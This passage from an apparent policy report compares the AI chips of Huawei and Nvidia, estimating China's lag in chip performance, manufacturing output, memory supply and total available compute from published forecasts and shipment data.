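The most common measure is peak speed, the number of arithmetic operations a chip could perform each second if it never had to wait for data. Manufacturers state it in trillions (TFLOP/s) or thousands of trillions (PFLOP/s) of operations per second. Chips work faster with shorter numbers, so a chip's speed with 4-bit numbers can be several times its speed with 16-bit numbers. A fair comparison uses the same number format for both chips, or uses total processing performance (TPP), which adjusts for the format.

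Chips always run below their peak speed in real use because they spend time waiting for data. Their actual speed also depends heavily on software. Developers have been refining programs for Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, since 2007. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is more than a decade younger and crashes more often.

Memory bandwidth is how fast data moves between the processor and its memory. It matters most for inference (running a finished model), because the chip has to keep rereading the model from memory. Training depends more on arithmetic speed, and also on the links between chips, because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly.

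An analyst can also ignore performance and compare process nodes, by looking up when Nvidia last used the process that the Chinese chip uses.

Chips can rank differently on different measures, so manufacturers can choose the measures that favor their own. In November 2026 the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX reported that its Tiangai 300 beat Nvidia's H200 "on selected metrics", according to DIGITIMES's *News tagged Ascend* (2026). An older example is the BR100, which the Chinese start-up Biren released in 2022. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists its peak speed as 1,024 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, compared with 989 for Nvidia's H100 of the same year. By that measure China had no lag. But Biren relied on TSMC to make the chip, the export controls cut Biren off from TSMC, and the BR100 never reached large-scale production.

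### The Ascend 910C: two to four and a half years behind

The same table has enough data to date Huawei's Ascend 910C on several measures. The calculation below is this report's own, not Blablová and Rahman's.

They date the 910C to 2024 and give it a peak speed of 752 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. That falls between Nvidia's A100 (312 TFLOP/s, 2020) and H100 (989 TFLOP/s, 2022). If Nvidia's speed had grown by a constant percentage each month between those two chips, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, it would have reached 752 in:

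2020 + 2 × ln(752/312) / ln(989/312) = 2021.5

The 910C is therefore about 2.5 years behind on paper. The table repeats the calculation for other measures.

| Measure | Ascend 910C (2024) | When Nvidia reached that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | late 2021 | 2.1 years |
| Peak speed | 752 TFLOP/s | mid-2021 | 2.5 years |
| Speed in real use | 60% of an H100 | early 2021 | 2.9 years |
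| Links between chips | 540 to 800 GB/s | mid-2019 to mid-2021 | 2.6 to 4.5 years |
| Process node | 7 nm | 2020 | 4 years |

The process-node lag is longer than the peak-speed lag because Huawei's 910C joins two processors in one package. Each has a peak speed of 376 TFLOP/s, only a fifth faster than the A100, Nvidia's last 7 nm AI chip.

The figure for real use is the least reliable. The Standard's *New Huawei chip challenges Nvidia* traces it to a WeChat article about research by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The research reportedly found that the 910C reached "up to" 60 per cent of the H100's performance in inference. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* adds that hand-tuned software could improve the result. The finding is of little use for judging performance in training, although McGuire cites it as evidence that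 Nvidia's chips are far better for training.

The estimate for links is a range because sources disagree about the chip's link speed. Blablová and Rahman list 540 GB/s. Huawei says its next chip's 2 TB/s is 2.5 times as fast, which implies 800 GB/s for this one.

All five lags would be a year longer if the 910C were counted as a 2025 chip, as it arguably should be, because analysts were still calling it "upcoming" in spring 2025. The lags also make Chinese industry look more advanced than it is. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, a teardown found that the 910C's processors came from TSMC and its memory from South Korea. The lags therefore apply to a Huawei design made with foreign parts and don't show what China could have made alone.

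### Four estimates from 2025 and 2026

In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim put the lag of the 910C and its predecessor, the 910B, at "about four years", but didn't explain how he arrived at the number. His figure matches the process-node lag in the table, and is close to the lag for real use if the 910C counts as a 2025 chip. Heim also estimated that a Chinese developer might need 300,000 910Cs to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, the leading American chip at the time.

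Blablová and Rahman, writing for Epoch AI in July 2025, found the same threefold gap between the two chips. But they expected China to stay "at least one generation behind" for the next few years, unless the controls eroded or China solved several hard problems unusually quickly. Nvidia's main generations came out in 2020, 2022 and 2024, so their minimum lag is about two years, half the lag in the other estimate.

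Blablová and Rahman also argued that Chinese chips were catching up, because the gap in peak speed had been about tenfold in 2018. But Huawei appears to have lost ground after 2019, when its first Ascend 910 came out with twice the peak speed of Nvidia's V100. In Blablová and Rahman's table, Nvidia's best chip was 2.6 times as fast as Huawei's in 2022 and three times as fast in 2024.

They thought Chinese chips might match the memory bandwidth of other chips in the next generation, since bandwidth had grown by 24 per cent a year for Chinese chips and about 13 per cent for others. But the B200 had 2.5 times the 910C's bandwidth, and at those growth rates catching up would take ln 2.5 / ln(1.24/1.13), or about ten years. The gap widened in the next generation, with 4 TB/s for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and 22 TB/s for Nvidia's Rubin.

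In December 2025, McGuire estimated that the best American chips were five times as powerful as the best Chinese ones, and would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. He compared the TPP of chips that Nvidia and Huawei had sold or announced. Much of the increase from threefold to fivefold probably comes from Nvidia's newer B300 chip, which is designed for 4-bit numbers. Its TPP at 4 bits is about 4.5 times that of Huawei's 910C, but its 16-bit speed is only 3.3 times as high.

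McGuire also noticed that the Ascend 950, which Huawei planned for 2026, has a TPP of about 8,000, a third less than the earlier 910C's. He suggested that Chinese factories were struggling to make powerful chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei shrank each of the chip's two processors from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably because SMIC was now making them and large processors are more likely to contain a defect. The 950 may therefore be slower because Huawei is relying less on TSMC.

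Epoch AI itself estimated in September 2026 that Huawei's chips would stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. It put the current lag at four years because the 950 has half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. But a chip half as fast as one from 2022 must be more than four years behind in 2026. Interpolating between the A100 and H100, as for the 910C, gives a lag of about five years for the 950's TPP. Four years describes the 950's memory better. The 950DT's memory bandwidth is slightly higher than the H100's, which puts it about three and a half years behind, but the cheaper 950PR has only 1.6 TB/s, about what the A100 had in 2020.

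### How a steady lag can hide a growing ratio

Epoch AI expects the lag to stay fairly steady, even though it expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in peak speed to grow from 6.75-fold to 17.5-fold within about a year, when Rubin replaces the B300 as Nvidia's best chip. The lag is counted from the date when Nvidia passed Huawei's present level, and a new Nvidia chip doesn't change that date.

Over a longer period, the performance ratio grows even if the lag stays constant, provided the leader starts improving faster. A company that copied each Nvidia chip exactly four years later would have been selling the equivalent of an A100 in 2024, while Nvidia sold the B200, with 7.2 times the TPP. In 2026 it would be selling the equivalent of an H100 while Nvidia sold Rubin, with almost nine times the TPP.

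Converting a ratio into years also requires a growth rate for the right measure. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips had doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth took more than twice as long. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, compared the 950DT with Nvidia's GB300, a system built around the B300. Combining the two sets of figures gives:

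| Measure | Nvidia's advantage per chip | Equivalent in Nvidia's past progress |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | about 2-fold | 3.3 to 3.4 years |
| Arithmetic speed | about 5-fold | 3.3 years |
| Training speed in practice | 8- to 10-fold | 4.3 to 4.8 years |

A twofold gap in memory bandwidth represents as many years of lag as a fivefold gap in arithmetic speed. The last row assumes that practical training speed has grown as fast as 16-bit speed, which may be wrong. The table counts years back from the B300's release in 2025, so the 950DT's lag at the end of 2026 is a year or more longer than the table shows.

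Cunningham's estimates explain why Chinese developers can be fairly satisfied with Huawei's chips for inference but avoid them for training. In a leaked conversation with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly treated four Huawei chips as equal to one of Nvidia's. Cunningham considers that reasonable for inference, where the modelled gap is about threefold, but far too generous to Huawei for training. He calculates that 50,000 950DTs would need about 49 days for the main training run of a model like Kimi K3, a leading Chinese system. The same number of GB300s could theoretically do it in five.

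### Huawei's and Nvidia's roadmaps

Forecasts of the gap rely on what the two companies say they will sell. In September 2025 the Huawei executive Eric Xu announced three generations of Ascend chips, each with twice the computing power of the one before. He scheduled the 950 for 2026, the 960 for the end of 2027 and the 970 for the end of 2028 (Xu 2025, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*).

A year later, Huawei moved the planned release of the 960's training version forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027 (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). McGuire and Epoch AI both made their forecasts before this announcement, and the new date changes the ratio considerably. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia and assumes that the 960 keeps its planned speed.

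| Period | Nvidia's best chip, 4-bit speed | Huawei's best chip, 4-bit speed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | B300, 13.5 PFLOP/s | Ascend 950, 2 PFLOP/s | 6.75 |
| After Rubin's release | Rubin, 35 PFLOP/s | Ascend 950, 2 PFLOP/s | 17.5 |
| After the 960's release, early 2027 | Rubin, 35 PFLOP/s | Ascend 960, 4 PFLOP/s | 8.75 |
| 2028 | Rubin Ultra, about 38 PFLOP/s | Ascend 960, 4 PFLOP/s | 9.5 |

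If Huawei keeps to its new schedule, the seventeenfold gap will last months rather than years. It could return if Rubin Ultra is twice as fast as Rubin, which Epoch AI thinks possible. The 970 would halve the gap again at the end of 2028, but Nvidia plans to release a faster generation, Feynman, that year. Because the ratio rises with each Nvidia release and falls with each Huawei release, any single figure depends on the date chosen.

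The earlier date also shortens the lag, though by less. The 960's planned 8-bit speed is almost the same as the H100's, so it will be between four and five years behind in arithmetic when it comes out, instead of about five. It should be much closer in memory bandwidth, which Tom's Hardware lists as 9.6 TB/s, more than the B200 had in late 2024.

Huawei may not be able to keep doubling the speed of its chips. It promises that the 970 will be four times as fast as the 950, but Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase transistor density by only 20 per cent by the time the 970 comes out. The remaining factor of about 3.3 would have to come mostly from making processors larger or putting more of them in each package. Larger processors have lower yields, and a single fault in a larger package wastes more silicon and memory. Nvidia is also enlarging its packages, and TSMC, which makes them,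 plans to go from packages 5.5 times the size of the largest printable chip in 2026 to 14 times in 2028.

### LogicFolding

LogicFolding is Huawei's name for its plan to stack layers of transistors. Stacking raises the density and shortens some of the wires, because a signal can pass between layers instead of crossing the chip's surface. The 2026 Kirin phone processor is the first chip to use LogicFolding. Huawei reports 54 per cent more transistors per square millimetre than in the previous chip, and either 41 per cent lower power use or a 13 per cent higher clock speed, depending on the voltage.

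Epoch AI doesn't expect a stacked Ascend until 2030, because AI chips are much bigger and hotter than phone chips. In its example, if 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone processors work, the same density of defects would leave only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre processors working. If a factory stacked processors in pairs without testing them first, about half of the phone pairs would work, compared with less than 2 per cent of the large pairs. Testing processors before bonding them avoids some of this waste, but the factory still has to throw away the bad ones.

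Nvidia will probably have stacked chips before Huawei does. Its Feynman chips will reportedly use stacking in 2028, on TSMC's 1.6 nm process, while Huawei will be stacking 5 to 7 nm layers. LogicFolding could therefore help keep Huawei's lag from growing, but it won't give Huawei an advantage over Nvidia.

### Can more chips make up for weaker ones?

Huawei argues that customers should compare whole systems. Its CloudMatrix 384, launched in 2025, connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks to work as one computer. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 does the same with 72 chips in a single rack. SemiAnalysis described Huawei as "a generation behind in chips" but arguably a generation ahead in connecting them.

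Huawei's CloudMatrix system has 1.7 times the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's GB200 system, 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. Tom's Hardware also reported on a paper by Huawei and the start-up SiliconFlow in which CloudMatrix ran a DeepSeek model faster than systems using Nvidia's H100 or H800. An analyst who estimated the delay by comparing whole systems instead of individual chips could conclude that Huawei wasn't behind at all.

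That conclusion would be misleading, because Huawei used more than five times as many chips. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, will connect up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs, and Xu said it would have 6.7 times the computing power of the Nvidia rack due in 2026, which contains 72 Rubin chips. By those figures, Huawei needs about 114 times as many chips to get 6.7 times the power. Each Rubin chip therefore has the computing power of about 17 of Huawei's, which is the gap that McGuire and Epoch AI forecast.

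Still, customers care about the performance of the system they can buy, and good connections make weak chips more useful. In The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), the Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan argues that better packaging, networking and software are narrowing "the effective gap". How far they can narrow it depends on the computing task. Every chip in an NVL72 can exchange data with every other at full speed, whereas data going between distant chips in a SuperPoD passes through several shared layers of the network, where congestion may delay it. Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to tell how much this slows the system.

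Training a model is a harder test of a chip than running one. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek once failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers there to help, and went back to Nvidia chips. But the Chinese delivery company Meituan says it has since trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham finds this technically plausible, though Meituan hasn't disclosed how long the run took. According to DIGITIMES, DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Ascend 950s in 2027.

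Critics also point to the chips' electricity use. CloudMatrix draws 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for the Nvidia system, and it uses 2.3 times as much power per unit of computing speed. This is less of a handicap in China than it would be in the US. McGuire himself lists electricity generation among the areas where China equals or surpasses the US. The handicap may also be temporary. Cunningham estimates that the 950DT uses about as much energy as the GB300 for each word fragment it generates, and about a third as much as the 910C.

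Supply is a more serious problem, because Huawei can only compensate by using more chips if it can make enough of them. Even on very generous assumptions about production, McGuire calculated that Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia would build almost 300,000 racks. Huawei's systems are larger, but at the speed ratios above they would equal only about 12,500 Nvidia racks, or 4 per cent of Nvidia's total.

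## Estimates from the number of AI chips China can make

Analysts estimate how many AI chips Huawei can produce in a year by working through each stage of manufacturing, from blank wafer to finished chip. They then multiply that number by each chip's performance to get Huawei's annual output of computing power, usually given as a share of Nvidia's. Recent estimates of that share are mostly between 1 and 5 per cent.

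### From wafers to finished chips

The example below follows Huawei's Ascend 910C. The number of wafers is invented, and the other inputs come from published estimates.

1. SMIC sets aside 6,000 wafers a month for the chip, or 72,000 a year.
2. Each 910C contains two processors, and each processor is a single piece of silicon, or die, of about 665 square millimetres. About 80 fit on a round wafer 300 mm across, which gives 5.8 million dies.
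3. Many of these dies have defects. If defects land at random, the share of dies that work is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. Epoch AI's example of a factory where 70 per cent of phone processors work implies a D of 0.0026. At that rate only 18 per cent of the 910C's dies work, or about 1 million.
4. At two dies per chip, that is enough for about 510,000 chips.
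5. Each chip also needs eight 16-gigabyte stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so 510,000 chips need 4.1 million stacks. If Huawei can get only 2 million, it can finish 250,000 chips.
6. On paper a 910C is about three-quarters as fast as Nvidia's H100, so the year's output is worth about 190,000 H100s ("H100-equivalents").

Some chips also fail during packaging. Epoch AI assumes that a fifth do, which would bring the total down to about 150,000.

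The number of finished chips depends only on the scarcest input. In this example, if SMIC doubled the number of wafers, Huawei would still finish 250,000 chips and have more dies left over.

The third step also shows how much Huawei can gain from the Ascend 950's smaller dies. About 143 of them fit on a wafer and, at the same defect rate, 35 per cent work, so a wafer yields about 50 working dies instead of 14. Each is a third slower, but the wafer still produces more than twice as much computing power. SMIC's newer process may have a higher defect rate, which would reduce the number of extra working dies per wafer but increase the relative advantage of small dies over large ones.

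Even the number of wafers is uncertain. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) forecast that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, and called that conservative. Nikkei's February 2026 figure for all of China was under 20,000, but this was for wafers produced rather than capacity, which may explain part of the difference. At the defect rate above, even 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for 1.7 million 910Cs a year if the factories made nothing else.

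### How memory became the limit

In 2024, a shortage of processor dies limited China's output of AI chips. SMIC was struggling to make the dies, and Huawei relied on those it had illegally obtained from TSMC. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have enough capacity by the end of 2025 that dies would no longer limit output.

In December 2024, the US banned sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China but gave companies until the end of the month to comply. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in that time. China's total stockpile was about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Huawei 910C chips.

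Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out around the end of 2025, after which Huawei would depend on CXMT, China's main memory maker. They thought CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. With enough memory, Huawei could have made more than 5 million.

They also pointed out that in trade talks Beijing had asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or on access to TSMC. This is decent evidence that memory was the tightest constraint, though negotiators may also ask for whatever they think they can get.

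Huawei found a partial way around the HBM shortage. Its cheaper Ascend 950PR probably uses memory similar to the kind in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. This memory is slower than HBM, so Huawei designed the chip for the stage of inference in which the model reads the user's prompt, which needs the least memory bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports a target of about 750,000 950PRs for 2026. Production of the 950PR depends on SMIC rather than on HBM supply, so the limiting step now differs between Huawei's chips.

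### Forecasts for 2025

The best-known production estimate came from the US government. On 12 June 2025, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told a House subcommittee that Huawei's capacity to make Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000". Zafar reports in *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already used the number, and that a congressman asked Kessler whether it covered all Chinese AI chips or only Huawei's. Kessler answered about Huawei's chips. He also warned against taking comfort in the figure, because China was "catching up quickly".

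People familiar with Huawei's plans gave a higher figure of 300,000 to 400,000, according to McGuire. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues called the 200,000 estimate "significantly off the mark" and forecast 805,000 chips, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs.

Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips, according to data from the market research firm IDC reported in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Patel and colleagues' forecast was within 1 per cent of that number, while the Commerce Department's upper limit was about a quarter of it. Patel and colleagues had the advantage of forecasting three months later, when two-thirds of the year was over, but that can't explain a fourfold gap.

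Lawmakers were asking how many chips Huawei would have, and Kessler didn't say that the estimate covered only production capacity. If it did, that could explain why it differs from IDC's count of shipments, since a chip that Huawei shipped in 2025 could contain a die that TSMC had made earlier and memory from Samsung. If Kessler meant chips made entirely in China, 200,000 could even have been too high, because China was making very little HBM.

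The estimate from Huawei's side may cover only 910Cs. A news report reposted on SemiWiki put Huawei's 2025 output at about 1 million dies and its 2026 plan at 600,000 910Cs, twice the 2025 number. Each 910C has two dies, so the 300,000 made in 2025 would have used 600,000 dies. If the other 400,000 went into the older 910B, which has only one die, Huawei made about 700,000 chips in total. The figures of 1 million dies, 700,000 chips and 300,000 910Cs could then all refer to 2025 output.

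### Forecasts for 2026

In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that US officials expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*. This was at least ten times the estimate for 2025 that Kessler had given six months earlier. Each estimate supported US policy at the time. Kessler was defending export controls before Congress, while the later estimate helped to justify selling H200s to China on the grounds that Huawei was becoming a serious rival.

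John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House Select Committee on China (2025), objected in a letter to Lutnick that because the 910C's main parts were foreign, it was "far from clear" that China could make the chip at scale, or at all.

Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips of all types in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. These figures are also from IDC, reported by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). If Huawei ships as many in the second half, its total for the year will be about 1.1 million. If shipments instead rise from the first half to the second by the same proportion as in 2025, the total will be about 1.5 million.

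| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, June 2025 | at most 200,000 | – |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 | – |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | under 1 million |
| US officials, December 2025 | – | "a few million" 910Cs |
| McGuire's median case, December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire's high case, December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million |
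| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| Shipments according to IDC | 812,000 | 572,000 in the first half |

Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2026 will probably prove too low. They considered whether Huawei would use slower memory, but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models. Epoch AI's estimate includes 750,000 950PRs with slower memory, 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, 80,000 of the better 950DTs with smuggled HBM, and 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM. Only the 950DTs with Chinese HBM are the kind of chip that Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could keep making without foreign memory, and their number is close to the forecast.

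Huawei could have sold more. In September 2026 it admitted that it could not keep up with demand, as Peddie reported.

### McGuire's forecast

Many people in Washington cite McGuire's forecast of Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's. McGuire served on the National Security Council under Biden and argues for keeping the controls.

In the median case, Huawei makes 400,000 910Cs in 2025, 1 million chips in 2026 (half 910Cs and half 950s), and 2 million 950s in 2027. The high case doubles each of these numbers. Nvidia makes 4.5 million chips in 2025, and its production grows by 50 per cent a year to about 10.1 million in 2027. Each new Nvidia chip accounts for 20 per cent of production in its first year and 80 per cent in its second. McGuire multiplies each count by the chip's TPP.

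In the high case, Huawei's output is 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. In the median case it is under 3 per cent in 2025 and falls to 1 per cent in 2027.

Huawei's share falls from 5 to 2 per cent even though it makes five times as many chips. The 950 is slower than the 910C, so Huawei's compute grows only about 3.3-fold in two years. The fall in share implies that Nvidia's compute grows about eightfold. Nvidia's chip count rises only 2.25-fold, so most of its growth comes from faster chips.

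McGuire presented the high case as aggressive because its 800,000 chips for 2025 were double the highest public estimate he cited. He had missed Patel and colleagues' forecast of 805,000. He also cited a SemiAnalysis forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, which looks like its forecast for 2026. The high case's chip count turned out to be almost exactly right, but it slightly overstates Huawei's compute because about 150,000 of the chips shipped in 2025 were probably 910Bs.

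The high case is less plausible for 2026. McGuire counted chips without checking whether there would be enough memory for them, and 1 million 910Cs would need 8 million stacks of HBM, four times what Patel and colleagues expected from CXMT. His 2027 figures, however, may be too low, because Huawei has moved the faster Ascend 960 forward to early that year. If half of Huawei's 2027 chips were 960s, the high-case share would be 3 per cent instead of 2.

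### Lower estimates from IFP and Epoch AI

In October 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that Huawei's AI chip production in 2026 would be only 1 to 2 per cent of US production (*Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, 2025). IFP expected Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300s, compared with 6.89 million for the US. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, repeated the 1 to 2 per cent estimate to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026.

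For the same year, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia 23 million. That puts Huawei at just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's output, with an upper limit of 6 per cent. A B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 with 16-bit numbers, so IFP's range for Huawei is roughly 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate. IFP's US total is also lower than Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia alone. Both sides seem to have produced more than IFP expected, but Huawei exceeded the forecast by a larger proportion.

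| Estimate of Huawei's compute | Compared with | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, high case | Nvidia | 5% | 4% | 2% | – |
| McGuire, median case | Nvidia | under 3% | about 2% | 1% | – |
| IFP | all US production | – | 1–2% | – | – |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | Nvidia | – | under 4% | – | – |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | Nvidia | – | about 0.5% | – | about 1% |

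Unlike the others, the last row shows how much Huawei could make once foreign memory runs out. Chips with foreign memory account for about 40 per cent of the compute in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate.

But the row also leaves out the 950PR, whose memory is probably Chinese. If every chip that doesn't need foreign memory is counted, Huawei's output in 2026 would be a little over 2 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of its projection because Huawei's roadmap through 2029 includes no further models with the slower memory. Huawei could change that plan if HBM stays scarce.

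The 0.5 per cent is also very sensitive to timing, because CXMT is expanding so quickly. Epoch AI assumed that CXMT would reach its planned HBM capacity in December rather than January, and allowed another five months to turn a wafer into a finished chip. Together these assumptions cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. They affect the share much less in later years, when growth is slower.

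### From a 73-fold memory gap to an 11-fold one

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers. The ratio should fall to 11 by 2028, because CXMT is expected to raise its HBM capacity from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, and a larger share of its stacks should work.

One might expect Huawei's share of compute to rise almost sevenfold as a result. It only doubles, because Nvidia is also getting more computing power out of each gigabyte:

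| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Nvidia's advantage in compute (the two multiplied) | about 200-fold | about 100-fold |

By 2028, then, slow processors will hold Huawei back almost as much as scarce memory does.

The 2028 column depends heavily on Nvidia's Rubin Ultra chip, whose design Nvidia may still change. Epoch AI assumes the chip will have 256 gigabytes of memory, but reports have ranged from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. With a terabyte per chip, Nvidia could make only a quarter as many chips from the same supply of HBM, and its advantage in compute would be closer to 25-fold. The low end of Epoch AI's range for the gap is about 20-fold.

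The gap is also smaller for work that depends on memory bandwidth, such as much of inference. Epoch AI expects the total memory bandwidth of all the chips Huawei produces to rise from 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 per cent in 2028.

Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as it got from Chinese suppliers, its output would rise to only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion.

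Epoch AI also considered an optimistic scenario for 2030, in which China makes 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, which is still less than a fifth of what Nvidia should produce in 2028.

### Turning a share into a lag

A share of 4 per cent sounds like a lag of decades, but the lag is probably about three years.

In Epoch AI's estimate, Nvidia's 2026 output is 26 times Huawei's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to grow from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, or about 2.1-fold a year. The formula for the lag then gives:

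ln 26 / ln 2.1 = 4.4 years

But a lag depends on how fast the leader grew in the past, and Nvidia has been growing faster than that. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it would make 4 to 5 million AI chips in 2025, about twice as many as in 2024. That implies about 2.25 million in 2024, when its main products were the H100 and close relatives. Counting each as one H100, Nvidia's output grew about tenfold by 2026, or 3.2-fold a year:

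ln 26 / ln 3.2 = 2.8 years

By this estimate, Huawei is making about as much compute in 2026 as Nvidia made in 2023. That puts Huawei about three years behind in output, a shorter lag than SMIC's five or six years in manufacturing processes, even though a 26-fold gap in output looks much worse.

Huawei's lag behind Nvidia would grow to nearly five years if Huawei lost access to foreign memory. Epoch AI expects China to make enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, an amount Nvidia passed in about 2023.

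The catch-up time is even less certain. If Huawei's output grows from 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to 1 million in 2028, it is growing far more slowly than Nvidia's and at that rate will never catch up. But Huawei's output of chips with Chinese HBM rises from 0.5% to 1% of Nvidia's output over the same two years. At that pace it would match Nvidia's in about 2041. Both results come from the same forecast and differ only in whether the 2026 figure includes chips with foreign or slower memory.

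### Other chipmakers

All of these comparisons count only Huawei on the Chinese side, and most leave out Nvidia's American competitors. McGuire thought that including every company would make the US lead look larger, because Huawei probably accounts for a larger share of China's output than Nvidia does of America's.

IDC's figures for 2025 cast some doubt on that. Huawei shipped only about half of the 1.65 million Chinese AI chips. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, shipped 265,000, and Baidu's Kunlunxin and the specialist chipmaker Cambricon shipped 116,000 each. If the other Chinese chips were as powerful as Huawei's, counting them would roughly double the Chinese total.

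Other Chinese companies' chips are probably much weaker than Huawei's. McGuire put Cambricon's best chip at 80 per cent of the performance of Nvidia's A100, which makes it about a third as fast as Huawei's 910C. If that is typical, the other companies add about 34 per cent to Huawei's compute. McGuire estimated that Google's chips would add the same proportion to Nvidia's in 2025, so the high-case share stays at 5 per cent. Including AMD and Amazon would lower it. If the other Chinese chips were all as good as Huawei's, the share would be between 7 and 8 per cent before counting AMD and Amazon.

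Other Chinese companies also face the memory shortage, since they compete with Huawei for the same HBM. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75 per cent of CXMT's supply in 2026 and 65 per cent in 2028. If Huawei's competitors used the rest as efficiently as Huawei does, China's total output using Chinese HBM would reach about 1.5 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2028, compared with 1 per cent for Huawei alone.

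China looks much stronger when estimates count chips instead of compute. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.12 million high-end AI chips for data centres in 2026, about 13 per cent of the world market. DIGITIMES describes this as a 136 per cent increase, which implies about 900,000 chips in 2025. IDC counted 1.65 million for that year, probably because it included many weaker chips that DIGITIMES leaves out.

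## Estimates from all the computing power Chinese firms can use

Huawei's output understates how much compute Chinese AI developers have, because most of it comes from elsewhere. Chinese firms have bought American chips legally, obtained smuggled ones, and rented others in foreign data centres. Nvidia makes about 26 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026, but most estimates put total US compute at five to nine times China's, a lag of about two or three years.

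### A count of every source

The most detailed public count is *How Much Compute Does China Have?* from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics. It covers chips that Chinese firms owned or could rent by roughly the end of 2025 and converts them to H100-equivalents based on their peak speed with 8-bit numbers.

| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of total |
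|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese companies' own chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

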